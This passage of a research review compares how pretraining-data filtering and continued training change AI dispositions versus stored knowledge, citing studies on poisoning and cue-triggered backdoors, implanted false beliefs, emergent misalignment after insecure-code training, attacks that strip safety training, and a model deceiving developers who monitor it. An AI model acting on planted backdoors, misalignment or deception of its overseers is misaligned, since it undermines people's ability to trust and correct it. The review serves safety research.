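WMDP, the source of O'Brien and colleagues' biology questions, has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry (*ICCU*, 2026). WMDP's developers wanted to publish the questions, so they chose knowledge that is related to hazards but fairly harmless in itself. A low score is therefore only indirect evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

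Some of the questions have little to do with danger at all. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a manual check of 128 cybersecurity questions, 20 of which tested harmless knowledge. The model in that study scored 58% before any unlearning. If it then guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its 58% on the others, it would score

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) / 128 ≈ 30%.

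An experimenter who expected perfect removal to give 25% would wrongly conclude that some dangerous knowledge had survived.

Models can also guess the answers to many of the biology questions. The three large models that O'Brien and colleagues used to remove guessable questions chose correctly 50% to 55% of the time when shown only the answer options. On the 405 questions that all three got right, the strict filter lowered accuracy from 73% to 49%, a larger drop than on the other questions. This suggests that guessing from the options also takes some familiarity with biology.

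O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the annealing data of filtered models. They expected this to make the models less knowledgeable, but the biology scores often went up. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the answer options, in which case the higher scores would be misleading. Because the filtered models had not learned the true facts, the experiment does not show whether training on false information would remove that knowledge from an unfiltered model.

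Procedural knowledge is an even larger gap, because a four-option multiple-choice test like WMDP can't measure most of it. A typical WMDP question is which immune mechanism gives mice partial protection against a second strain of flu. A model needs to recognise only one association to answer it, but to plan laboratory work it would have to choose the steps, put them in order, and work out what went wrong when one failed.

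A factual score also does not reliably estimate procedural ability. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which depends on one fact, and a single mistake ruins the result. A model with a 90% chance of recalling each fact would succeed 35% of the time. At 80%, it would succeed only 11% of the time, so a modest loss of facts would remove most of the ability. But a procedure may also draw on general skills that the model learned from thousands of harmless documents, and those skills could remain even after thorough filtering.

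Another test by O'Brien and colleagues gives some support to the second possibility. They had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models scored near chance when they answered from memory, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed stored facts but left the ability to read and use technical biology largely intact. If an ability barely differs between the filtered and unfiltered models, continued pretraining has almost no gap to close, and g for that ability means little.

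Direct tests of procedure would need more capable models. EleutherAI's models have had no chat training, don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves, so researchers can test them with short questions but not by asking for long plans. Rathi and Radford similarly complain that the field's existing tests either require abilities that appear only in large models or focus on knowledge. They gave their largest models chat training and had them answer common health questions in free text. One model, trained without medical documents, wrote that colds occur below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. But these questions also mostly test facts, such as how adults catch botulism or whether lung cancer is curable.

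## Why might dispositions and facts respond differently?

A short training run on clean text roughly halves how often GPT-2 produces toxic text, while knowledge of ordinary facts and hazardous biology seems to last through runs at least as long. One possible explanation is that a disposition depends mostly on the probability the model assigns to each kind of writer, while knowledge of a fact depends mostly on what nearly all of those writers would say. A simpler explanation is that clean text gives the model counterexamples to toxic writing but only omits the facts, without contradicting them.

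### A language model as a mixture of writers

Many kinds of people wrote the training text, so we can treat a model's predictions as a weighted average over kinds of writer. The probability of a continuation y after a prompt x is then

p(y | x) = Σ_z w(z | x) · p(y | x, z),

where z is a kind of writer, w(z | x) is the probability that such a person is writing, and p(y | x, z) is the probability that this person would continue with y. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes pretrained models this way, and adds that any short list of traits leaves out most of what distinguishes one individual from another. A "toxic writer" is therefore shorthand for a large and varied group.

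Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, reduce the sum to two parts, one badly behaved and one well behaved. They note that such a split is always mathematically possible, so the formula explains nothing by itself. The explanation depends on a further claim, which could be wrong, that training on clean text mostly changes the weights in the sum and hardly changes what each writer would say.

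To see why it might, suppose the weights come from scores a_z, with w_z = e^(a_z) / Σ_k e^(a_k). Training on a text y raises log p(y | x), and the push on each score is

∂ log p(y | x) / ∂a_z = r_z − w_z, where r_z = w_z · p(y | x, z) / p(y | x).

Here r_z is the probability that writer z produced the text, given the text itself. The push on the parameters θ_z that determine what writer z would say is

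r_z · ∂ log p(y | x, z) / ∂θ_z.

Training a model on text that a writer almost certainly did not produce lowers the weight the model gives that writer, but teaches the model almost nothing about how that writer writes.

For example, suppose the toxic writer has a weight of 0.10 and is 1,000 times less likely than the other writers to produce a given polite paragraph. Then r is about 0.00011. The push on the toxic writer's score is about −0.10, while the formula multiplies any change in what the toxic writer would say by r, which is about 900 times smaller.

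Over a whole corpus, the average r is roughly the share of documents by toxic writers. If a filter misses enough abuse to leave 1% of the new text toxic, training lowers the weight on the toxic writer until it reaches 0.01. Suppose the toxic writer produces toxic text half the time and everyone else does so 0.1% of the time. As the weight falls from 0.10 to 0.01, the rate of toxic output falls from 5.1% to 0.6%, even though what the toxic writer would write has not changed.

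The prompt also changes how much weight each writer gets. If a prompt is 100 times more likely to come from a toxic writer, clean training lowers the toxic writer's weight given that prompt from 92% to 50%, so the rate of toxic output falls only from 46% to 25%. The measured results show a similar pattern. GPT-2's estimated toxicity per sample fell by a factor of about four with no prompt, but only 2.3 with toxic prompts. Those estimates are rough, so the agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence.

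The formula also implies diminishing returns. On perfectly clean text, the gradient on the toxic writer's score is about equal to that writer's remaining weight, so it shrinks as the weight falls. Under plain gradient descent, reducing the weight from 1% to 0.1% would take about ten times as long as reducing it from 10% to 1%. Real training programs rescale their updates, so the ratio will differ, but we should still expect some toxicity to remain.

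### Facts that the new text never mentions

Nearly every writer who mentions the tallest mountain names Everest, so changing how much weight the model gives to each writer hardly affects the model's answer.

Let g_f be the gradient of the fact's log-probability and g_d the gradient of the new text's log-probability. After one small update with learning rate η, the fact's log-probability changes by about

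η · (g_f · g_d).

A sentence that names K2 as the tallest mountain makes this product strongly negative. If the model gives Everest a probability of 0.9 at that point in the sentence, the push on Everest's score is −0.9. A recipe doesn't name mountains, so it has no direct effect on that score. The product can still differ from zero because the recipe and the Everest fact use many of the same parameters, so training on the recipe may strengthen or weaken the model's recall of the fact.

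*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) separates two kinds of interference by training models on new facts without repeating old ones. In small models trained from scratch, recall of the old facts collapsed and then returned. A shift common to all the facts had temporarily hidden them. Changes specific to each fact accumulated more slowly and caused lasting forgetting. In a pretrained language model, recall of the old facts returned only when the new facts' answers could not be predicted from their subjects.

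*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar difference between losing a fact and failing to produce it. After a model learned later facts, it no longer gave some of the earlier ones in answer to any question. Yet when the model had learned these earlier facts from repeated statements, they kept about 69% of the log-probability gain from that training. In about the same share of the failed answers, the model gave the newest fact it had learned. The new facts seem to have replaced the old ones in the model's answers without erasing them.

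A model's factual answers can also change because it is imitating a different kind of writer. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic bird names and then answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. The model could give that answer while still knowing that there are now 50. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) found in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that fine-tuning on one set of facts made a model more truthful about topics outside that set. They suggest that the training made the model favour truthful writers in general. A change in disposition can therefore affect the results of a factual test.

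### Frequency, redundancy and the amount to be changed

Frequency affects dispositions and facts differently. Each document has a writer, so a clean corpus of 150,000 documents gives the model 150,000 pieces of evidence about how common toxic writers are, but it may contain no evidence about a particular virus.

How well a model learned a fact depends mainly on how often the fact appeared in the original training text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) measured the trace that a single copy of a document leaves in OLMo 2. Tracking these traces over time showed that later training overwrote most of what the early documents left. At the end of training, the early documents still seemed to have left traces as strong as those of later ones, because the late documents arrived when the learning rate was low and their traces were weaker to begin with.

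A fact is harder to remove when the model's other knowledge supports it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported one false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web documents. Models trained this way adopted plausible falsehoods, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, and kept to them when another model argued against them. They held claims that contradicted basic science less firmly. For example, a model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but still identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

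Changing a disposition can also take much less information than changing many facts. The chance of drawing 50 clean documents in a row is 0.5% if 10% of documents are toxic, and 61% if 1% are. Fifty clean documents favour the lower rate by about 117 to 1, which is roughly 7 bits of evidence. Replacing the birthplaces of 2,000 people with other cities from a list of 1,000 would take about 10 bits per person, or 20,000 bits in total.

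Destroying facts takes much less information than replacing them, because random damage to the parameters can destroy them. But random damage would also harm everything else the model can do. Removing only 2,000 chosen facts requires training text that identifies them, which text that never mentions them can't do.

### Withheld or contradicted?

On the mixture account, toxicity is easy to change because it depends on a weight that every document affects. A rival account, which involves no special theory of dispositions, is that training changes what the text contradicts more readily than what it omits. Clean prose contradicts toxicity throughout, because it has something else wherever an abusive writer would have put an insult. A corpus without virology, however, contains no alternative answers to questions about viruses. If the rival account is right, facts should change readily when the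 text contradicts them, and dispositions should last when the text merely omits them.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) tested the first prediction in *Layer of Truth*. They paired 52 well-known facts with plausible falsehoods, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France, or 78 instead of 79 as the atomic number of gold. They wrote each version in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and continued pretraining four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on these passages.

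The poison ratio is the share of passages that gave the false answer; the rest gave the true one. Each run lasted about 12,000 steps, or at most about 12 million tokens, with roughly 900 passages about each fact. The table's last column gives the true answer's score minus the false answer's at or near the final layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, averaged over the facts.

| Poison ratio | False answers, all four models | True score minus false score |
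|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | more than 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | more than 55% | −7.3 |

A difference of −1.5 makes the false answer about 4.5 times as likely as the true one, and −7.3 makes it about 1,500 times as likely. The largest model had the highest rate of false answers, about 64%. The share of answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25% to 35%, so the training mostly replaced right answers with the chosen falsehoods rather than just making the models vague.

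The preference for a falsehood usually appeared abruptly after a long period with little change. At a poison ratio of 100%, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps, or at most about a million tokens. At 10%, few answers changed, presumably because nine in ten passages restated the truth.

The preference for falsehoods arose mainly in the last third of the network. When Churina and colleagues replaced a poisoned model's internal state at one late layer with a clean model's, up to 56.8% of the false preferences reverted to the truth. This is weak evidence that the poisoned model still held the facts, because the replacement state already contains the clean model's answer. A better hint is that in the run with a ratio of 50%, the middle layers still showed little preference for the falsehoods at the end of training.

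The training also damaged the model's general abilities. The 3-billion-parameter model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 53% to between 37% and 41%. Churina and colleagues attribute such losses to the false content, but a control model trained only on true passages lost about as much, 15 to 17 points. The narrowness of the training text probably caused most of the damage. But general damage wouldn't make a model choose Marseille in particular, so the training also seems to have changed the model's knowledge of specific facts.

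Contrary to the argument from redundancy, Churina and colleagues report that common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones. But they measured only a preference between two answers, while Slocum and colleagues also checked whether a falsehood survived criticism. Common facts may be easy to override in a quick answer but hard to replace in the rest of the model's knowledge. Churina and colleagues also tested only 52 facts, so the difference could come from how plausible each falsehood was.

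The training text in *Layer of Truth* consisted entirely of passages about the chosen facts, a far higher concentration than in any normal corpus. Slocum and colleagues implanted many of their falsehoods using documents that were half ordinary web text, so the effect does not depend on that extreme concentration. But neither study trained a matching model on text that omitted the facts, so neither measures how much more a model's knowledge changes when the text contradicts a fact than when it leaves the fact out.

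### Dispositions that the new text leaves alone

Testing the rival account's second prediction requires a disposition that ordinary text doesn't contradict, such as a behavior that appears only after a particular cue. Text without the cue contains no examples of a different response to that cue.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a cue-triggered behavior in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens at Pythia's usual batch size. The behavior's success rate began at almost 100% and fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had planted the behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also reports that a cue-triggered behavior from pretraining survived clean chat training.

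The table puts these results next to earlier ones.

| | Withheld | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Souly and colleagues: a cue-triggered behavior faded slowly over billions of clean tokens. Brazilek and Tidmarsh: compassion for animals faded after 5,000 unrelated samples. | Gehman and colleagues: clean prose roughly halved toxicity. Baines and colleagues: following the Charter fell from 90% to 13% after 2% of the examples favoured the cheapest crew. |
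| Fact | Oji and colleagues: 500 facts lost about one point in English, although replay still mentioned them. Chang and colleagues: newly learned invented facts faded gradually. | Churina and colleagues: false answers rose above 55% at high poison ratios. Slocum and colleagues: plausible falsehoods took hold, but those that clashed with basic science were fragile. |

Training on text that contradicted a disposition or a fact changed it a lot, while training on text that left it out usually changed it slowly. This fits the rival account better than a sharp divide between dispositions and facts. The main exception is the newly learned compassion for animals. Because the experiments differ in model, training length and scoring, we can't tell from the table whether contradiction changes dispositions faster than facts, or the reverse.

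The two accounts still make different predictions about a disposition tied to one subject. Suppose a model tends to portray AI systems as deceitful, and we train it further on honest, friendly writing about cooking. If the tendency depends on how much weight the model gives to deceitful writers in general, this training should weaken it. If it depends on a learned association between AI and deceit, the training should not change it, just as it should not change what the model knows about Everest. In that case, filtering out all discussion of AI would remove examples of the disposition from the corpus without providing any counterexamples.

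The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning a chat model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Misaligned answers almost disappeared under ordinary prompts. When prompts asked for answers in a code format that resembled the original training, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%.

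For comparison, a GPT-4o model trained on a mix of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the same code format. The later chat training therefore seems to have removed most of the tendency even in a format it did not directly address, as expected from a shared weight. The cue-triggered behavior in Pythia looks more like a separate association. Both mechanisms may operate, with general dispositions closer to a shared weight and narrow habits closer to separate associations.

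### Evidence from inside networks

A real network has no separate list of writers and weights, so support for the mixture account has to come from internal activity that plays a similar role. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strengthened when narrow training made the model broadly misaligned. According to a summary by Marks and colleagues, the same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Increasing it made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made the model less misaligned. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes broad misalignment to a shift in one underlying control variable rather than to the spread of separate errors.

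Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a variable in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a chat model, before any harmful training. The model processed identical answers after two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. The differences in its internal activity, which has 5,120 dimensions, lay largely along a few "persona directions" shared across four unrelated topics. When Nadaf blocked these directions while fine-tuning the model on harmful data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

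A change in a small part of the network's activity can produce a broad change of disposition, as the mixture account requires. But blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the harmful data, so the intervention may have prevented learning more generally. The experiment began with a chat model, so it can't show that the directions formed during pretraining.

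Nadaf also found that the model's loss depends quite strongly on its dispositions, curving about seven times as sharply along the persona directions as along random ones. So if dispositions do move easily, the reason is probably that the training text pushes them consistently in one direction, rather than that the loss barely depends on them.

Other evidence suggests that harmful training changes more than which character a model plays by default. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, told models to play 100 specified characters and answer a questionnaire about morality. If only the default had changed, naming the character should have restored the earlier answers, but it did not. In GPT-4o, the share of answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, compared with 48% after training on secure code. Each character's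 answers also became less consistent from one attempt to the next.

In the mixture formula, p(y | x, z) had changed as well as w(z | x). The rise with secure code shows that even harmless fine-tuning can cause some of this change. Both fine-tuning runs were narrow and used code, so varied, clean prose might do less damage to the other characters. In its *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that selection among characters is an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure that it explains their behavior completely.

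### Results that would refute the mixture account

The mixture formula limits how much worse a model can get at predicting toxic text. Let w be the toxic writer's weight before clean training and w′ the lower weight after it. If nothing else changes, then for any text y,

p_after(y) / p_before(y) ≥ w′ / w.

A tenfold fall in the weight can therefore make a toxic text at most ten times less likely. This limit is the same however long the text is, because the first few words reveal what kind of person is writing. For a tweet of 20 tokens, perplexity can rise by a factor of at most 10^(1/20), or about 12%. For a passage of 100 tokens, it can rise by at most about 2.3%.

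Xu and colleagues found that detoxification substantially raised perplexity on toxic tweets. A rise larger than the fall in the toxic writer's weight could cause by itself would mean that the training had also changed what that writer would say. To apply this test, a researcher would need an independent estimate of the fall in weight, because a larger fall allows a larger rise. A thousandfold fall, for example, would allow a rise of about 41% on the same tweet.

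Another test would start with a model that learned a disposition and a set of facts together, from equal numbers of documents on one subject. A researcher would continue pretraining one copy of the model on well-behaved text about other subjects, and another copy on text that contradicts the disposition and the facts equally often. If the mixture account is right, the first copy should lose the disposition faster than the facts, because well-behaved text on any subject lowers the weight the model gives to badly behaved writers.

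If the disposition lasted as long as the facts in the first copy, the mixture account would be wrong for that disposition. If the disposition and the facts also changed equally fast in the second copy, the apparent contrast between values and facts would be a difference in whether the later text contradicts what the model learned.

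## Is the disposition removed, or only less likely to show?

On the mixture account, training on clean text makes a model less likely to imitate toxic writers but hardly changes what it would write when imitating them. With the right prompt, the model could still be as toxic as before. The number of insults it produces under ordinary prompts would still fall sharply, while a biology test given with worked examples or after brief retraining would show that its knowledge had survived. Part of the contrast may therefore come from measuring dispositions by default behavior and knowledge by the best answer that prompting or retraining can produce.

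### Scoring both in the same way

Let t be the probability that a certain kind of content comes up in a reply, and c the probability that it is competent or correct when it does. The default score is then

D = t · c.

Elicitation pushes t towards 1, so it mostly measures c.

Suppose 10% of a model's replies contain insults (t) and 80% of those insults are effective, so 8% of its replies contain an effective insult (D). If training on clean text lowers t to 4%, D falls to 3.2%. But a prompt full of quarrelling could raise t again, and 80% of the insults would still be effective.

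Further training can also make a model mention a fact less often without removing its knowledge of that fact. Suppose 30% of a model's answers about Nepal mention the height of Everest, and 95% of those give the right figure. Further training on recipes might lower the share that mention it to 10%. The share of all answers that give the right height would then fall from 28.5% to 9.5%, although the model would still answer a direct question correctly 95% of the time. Someone who counted only unprompted mentions would wrongly conclude that the model had lost two-thirds of its knowledge.

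There are four possible tests:

| | Ordinary prompts | Best effort to draw it out |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | How often is the model's text abusive? | How abusive is it with abusive examples in the prompt, or after brief training on abuse? |
| Knowledge | How often does the fact come up, correctly, in free writing? | Does the model give the fact when asked with worked examples, or relearn it quickly? |

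Much of the evidence for the claim compares the top left cell with the bottom right one, but a fair comparison would stay within one column. The limited evidence on the other two cells makes the contrast smaller. The specialised models that Harmon and colleagues tested seemed to have forgotten far more when the prompt contained no worked examples. After training on the cleanest documents, GPT-2 still produced toxic text in response to many toxic prompts.

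### Old abilities beneath new behavior

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, came close to directly testing continued pretraining on filtered text. They pretrained a 91-million-parameter model on synthetic children's stories, some of which had a plot twist and were labeled as such. They then trained it further on the same kind of stories with all the twist stories removed. For comparison, they pretrained another model only on stories without twists.

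Finally, they trained the models on twist stories and tracked how often the models wrote a twist when asked for one. The table gives the results for the higher of two learning rates.

| Model | Before relearning | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training without twist stories | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with twist labels on stories that had no twist | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
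| Pretrained without twist stories | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Most of the ability remained after the filtered training. The model in the first row recovered within 30 steps, while the model that had never trained on twists took between 300 and 3,000 to reach the same rate.

The second row shows the effect of training on text that contradicts the behavior instead of only withholding it. These stories were labeled as having a twist but had none. After this training, the model produced a twist on request no more often than the model pretrained without twists, but it still regained the ability faster.

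The share of the gap that continuation closes, g, depends heavily on the choice of test. If the starting model wrote a twist 80% of the time and would still do so after 30 more steps, withholding twists gives a g of (80 − 44)/(80 − 12), or 0.53, before relearning and about zero after 30 steps. The same model can therefore seem to have lost half of the trait or none of it. Contradicting twists gives a g of 1 before relearning and about 0.5 after it.

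The percentages are noisy. Nearly all are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests each comes from about 16 stories and could easily be off by 10 points. But the models' loss on twist stories shows the same pattern. The models with further training recovered within 30 to 300 steps and reached a lower loss than the model pretrained without twists ever did.

Jain and colleagues call this kind of change a "wrapper", meaning that the retrained model does roughly the same computation as before and then slightly adjusts the result. In one experiment, they trained a small model to count one letter and then retrained it to count another. Under some conditions, switching off 5 to 15 neurons restored much of its ability to count the first letter.

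These counting experiments used learning rates of a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining rate, and the higher rate sometimes changed the model more deeply. Continued pretraining often raises the learning rate back towards its earlier peak, so it may leave less of the old ability intact.

A model's underlying toxicity can also persist when its behavior becomes politer. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a medium-sized GPT-2 before and after preference training, which makes the better of two continuations more likely and the worse one less likely. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

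To see what had changed, they looked at the parts of each layer that add to the model's internal state x. The output of such a part is

Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢ, with mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ).

Here kᵢ is the pattern that switches unit i on, vᵢ is what the unit adds, and σ is a function that stays near zero unless the pattern is present. Some of the vᵢ make swearwords more likely. Preference training hardly changed these vectors or the patterns that activate them, but many tiny changes elsewhere moved x away from those patterns, so mᵢ fell for the toxic units. Lee and colleagues could restore the model's original toxicity by slightly altering its parameters.

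However, preference training may change a model unusually little, because its objective keeps the new model close to the old one. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why the changes were so small and widely spread. Continued pretraining has no such constraint, so it may alter the toxic units more.

A more theoretical argument comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They treat a model as a program that compresses all its training data at once and has limited room, so that it gives priority to the larger datasets. When a little new data arrives, their theorem implies that

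size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset

is roughly the same for every older dataset. They compare this to springs in a row, where the weakest stretches most. If a model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 1 billion tokens about good conduct, a small disturbance would damage its fit to the second set about 500 times as much. The model would drift back towards its pretraining behavior.

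Ji and colleagues report such a drift in models of several types and sizes, and the pull is stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data. The theorem doesn't account for the order of training, though, and recent text influences a real model disproportionately. The rule also applies to facts as much as to values, so it would hold equally for a small dataset about botany added late in training.

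Newer results are mixed. In the 2026 experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, training on harmless chat removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment, even when the prompt resembled the original harmful training. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that such training only hides an intact disposition. But safety training can sometimes be undone as easily as the older studies suggest. In *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary model refused nearly all harmful requests after safety training, then complied with 38.8% of them after a little further training on school mathematics.

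### Filtering out bad conduct from the start

If later training only covers up a disposition, a developer might prefer that the model never acquire it. Because a model's knowledge of toxicity is so hard to remove, Li and colleagues instead proposed strengthening it to give later training a clearer target.

Their argument rests on how a network stores concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measure a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other,

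Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8 with some harmless concept, pushing the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units along the harmless one. In a toy network, a concept became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

The table compares two language models trained on the same amount of clean web text, one with no 4chan posts added and one with enough added to make up 10% of its training data. The toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from toxicity as it generates text.

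| Pretraining data | Later treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

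Before treatment, the model trained on filtered data was less toxic than the one trained on 4chan, as one would expect. After preference training, the 4chan model was the less toxic of the two, with almost the same increase in general loss. The evidence from steering is weaker than the headline result suggests. At a similar loss, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but no less toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues got their lowest toxicity scores with strong steering, which raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23.

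An automated search also tested whether prompts could be found that would make the models give harmful answers. With strong steering, the search succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the clean model and 38.5% for the other model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

Maini and colleagues tested filtering in a more realistic setting, with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They gave web documents a safety score from 0 (harmless) to 5, then built up a training corpus in stages. All the models received the same chat and safety training, followed by further training on mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

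| Pretraining data | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten versions of documents scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals based on documents scored 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Plus lessons on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the result five points worse. Maini and colleagues think a model with no examples of harmful content can't learn how to respond to it. The gap is small for a comparison of two models, but all the later stages, which added text about harm in a responsible setting, did better than the unfiltered model.

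The filter was also unusually strict. It kept only documents that scored 0, so it removed even mild treatments of sensitive subjects, such as a historical account of a massacre. A filter that removed only the worst abuse might have had a different effect.

Much of the same team returned to the question in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They added the rewritten documents and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on safe documents.

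With ordinary sampling, the model that had only safe documents throughout was the least safe base model. Starting 20% or 60% of the way through training gave the safest base models, and starting at 20% held up best after later training on mathematics. But starting at the beginning was best when the researchers labelled unsafe passages with a warning marker and had the model avoid continuations likely to produce that marker.

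Models that started on the special text earlier also trained on more of it, so the experiment doesn't isolate timing. The researchers reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of that text. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that none of the models trained on ordinary unfiltered data. The result shows that filtering alone is worse than filtering and then adding good examples, but not that it is worse than leaving the data unfiltered.

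In the same study, the safe-only model scored 6.0% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 12.7% for the model that had the rewritten documents from the start. Average scores over seven tests were almost equal, at 36.1% and 37.2%. A filter designed to improve conduct may therefore have left the model without a good deal of factual knowledge that the rewritten versions preserved. The rewriting model may also have added facts of its own.

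Tice and colleagues see the same pattern in their results, where stories about well-behaved AI systems helped more than filtering did. Even so, they think removing especially harmful examples may be necessary to prevent misaligned actions that no other part of training addresses.

### Precise knowledge and broad propensities

These results are puzzling because in biology, filtering from the start kept knowledge out of the models and made it slow to relearn. O'Brien and colleagues propose that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of documents, so a filter can remove its source. A propensity such as toxicity or willingness to help with a harmful request doesn't require precise information. They suggest that a model may even have to learn about bad behavior to avoid it.

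They tested part of this idea on two of Maini and colleagues' chat models, one pretrained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They used 250 harmful requests and several kinds of attack. One attack put examples of compliance in the prompt, and another trained the model for about 1,200 steps on 3,900 harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

On average, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to further training and much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text, worked well on both models.

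This supports the proposal, but the comparison with biology is uneven in several ways:

- The biology models had 6.9 billion parameters and no chat training, while these had 1.7 billion and had been through safety training.
- Every example in the attack demonstrated compliance, the one habit that the attack was meant to restore. A paper on virology teaches only the facts it contains.
- The grader scored both whether a model tried to comply and whether it succeeded, which mixes willingness with knowledge.

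Text in the prompt also weakens both kinds of filter. The filtered biology models answered questions almost as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included the abstract of the relevant paper. In each case, the prompt supplied what the filter had removed. But a few examples of compliance can affect the response to any harmful request, whereas each biology question needs its own source. The contrast between propensities and knowledge may therefore be largely in how much the prompt has to supply.

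Some results also fit the proposal poorly. For example, filtering out discussion of AI made Tice and colleagues' models less likely to choose misaligned actions. This tendency may be an exception because it depends on what the model has learned about one subject, AI systems, and so resembles knowledge more than general rudeness does.

Rathi and Radford describe another mixed case. They distinguish filtering for general character, filtering out stories that might make misalignment self-fulfilling, and filtering out information about how developers test and monitor models. The third removes knowledge to limit a disposition. A model inclined to deceive its developers would find it harder to do so without knowing how they covertly test it or read its reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues' proposal implies that this kind of filtering should last longer than the other two, though a model might still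 work out the tests from its general knowledge.

### Do the two orderings conflict?

O'Brien and colleagues propose that, after filtering, knowledge stays out and propensities come back, which reverses the order claimed for continued pretraining. Both can be true, because the claim about continued pretraining concerns how far training moves a trait the model already has, while the proposal concerns how much training it takes to restore a trait after filtering.

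As an invented example, suppose it takes 1 million tokens to shift a disposition in either direction, 300 million to teach a body of technical facts, and billions of unrelated tokens for those facts to fade. Continued pretraining on 10 million clean tokens would then change the disposition but leave the facts intact. An attack that trained a filtered model on 10 million tokens would restore the disposition but would not teach it the facts. Both results follow from the single assumption that dispositions take far fewer tokens to change, in either direction, than knowledge does.

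Some evidence supports that assumption. In Baines and colleagues' trading task, changing 164 examples overturned a disposition the model had learned from 190 million tokens. But the assumption makes the usual claim less encouraging, because if clean text easily makes a model politer, a little rude text may easily undo the change.

The reconciliation works only for dispositions that filtering from the start reduces. In Maini and colleagues' test, the filtered model complied with more harmful requests than the unfiltered one (43.8% against 38.8%), so the denominator of g is negative. If a continued model complied with only 30%, g would be (38.8 − 30)/(38.8 − 43.8), or about −1.8. The negative sign would suggest failure, although the model had improved. For such a disposition, g can't measure how well continuation reproduces the effect of filtering from the start.

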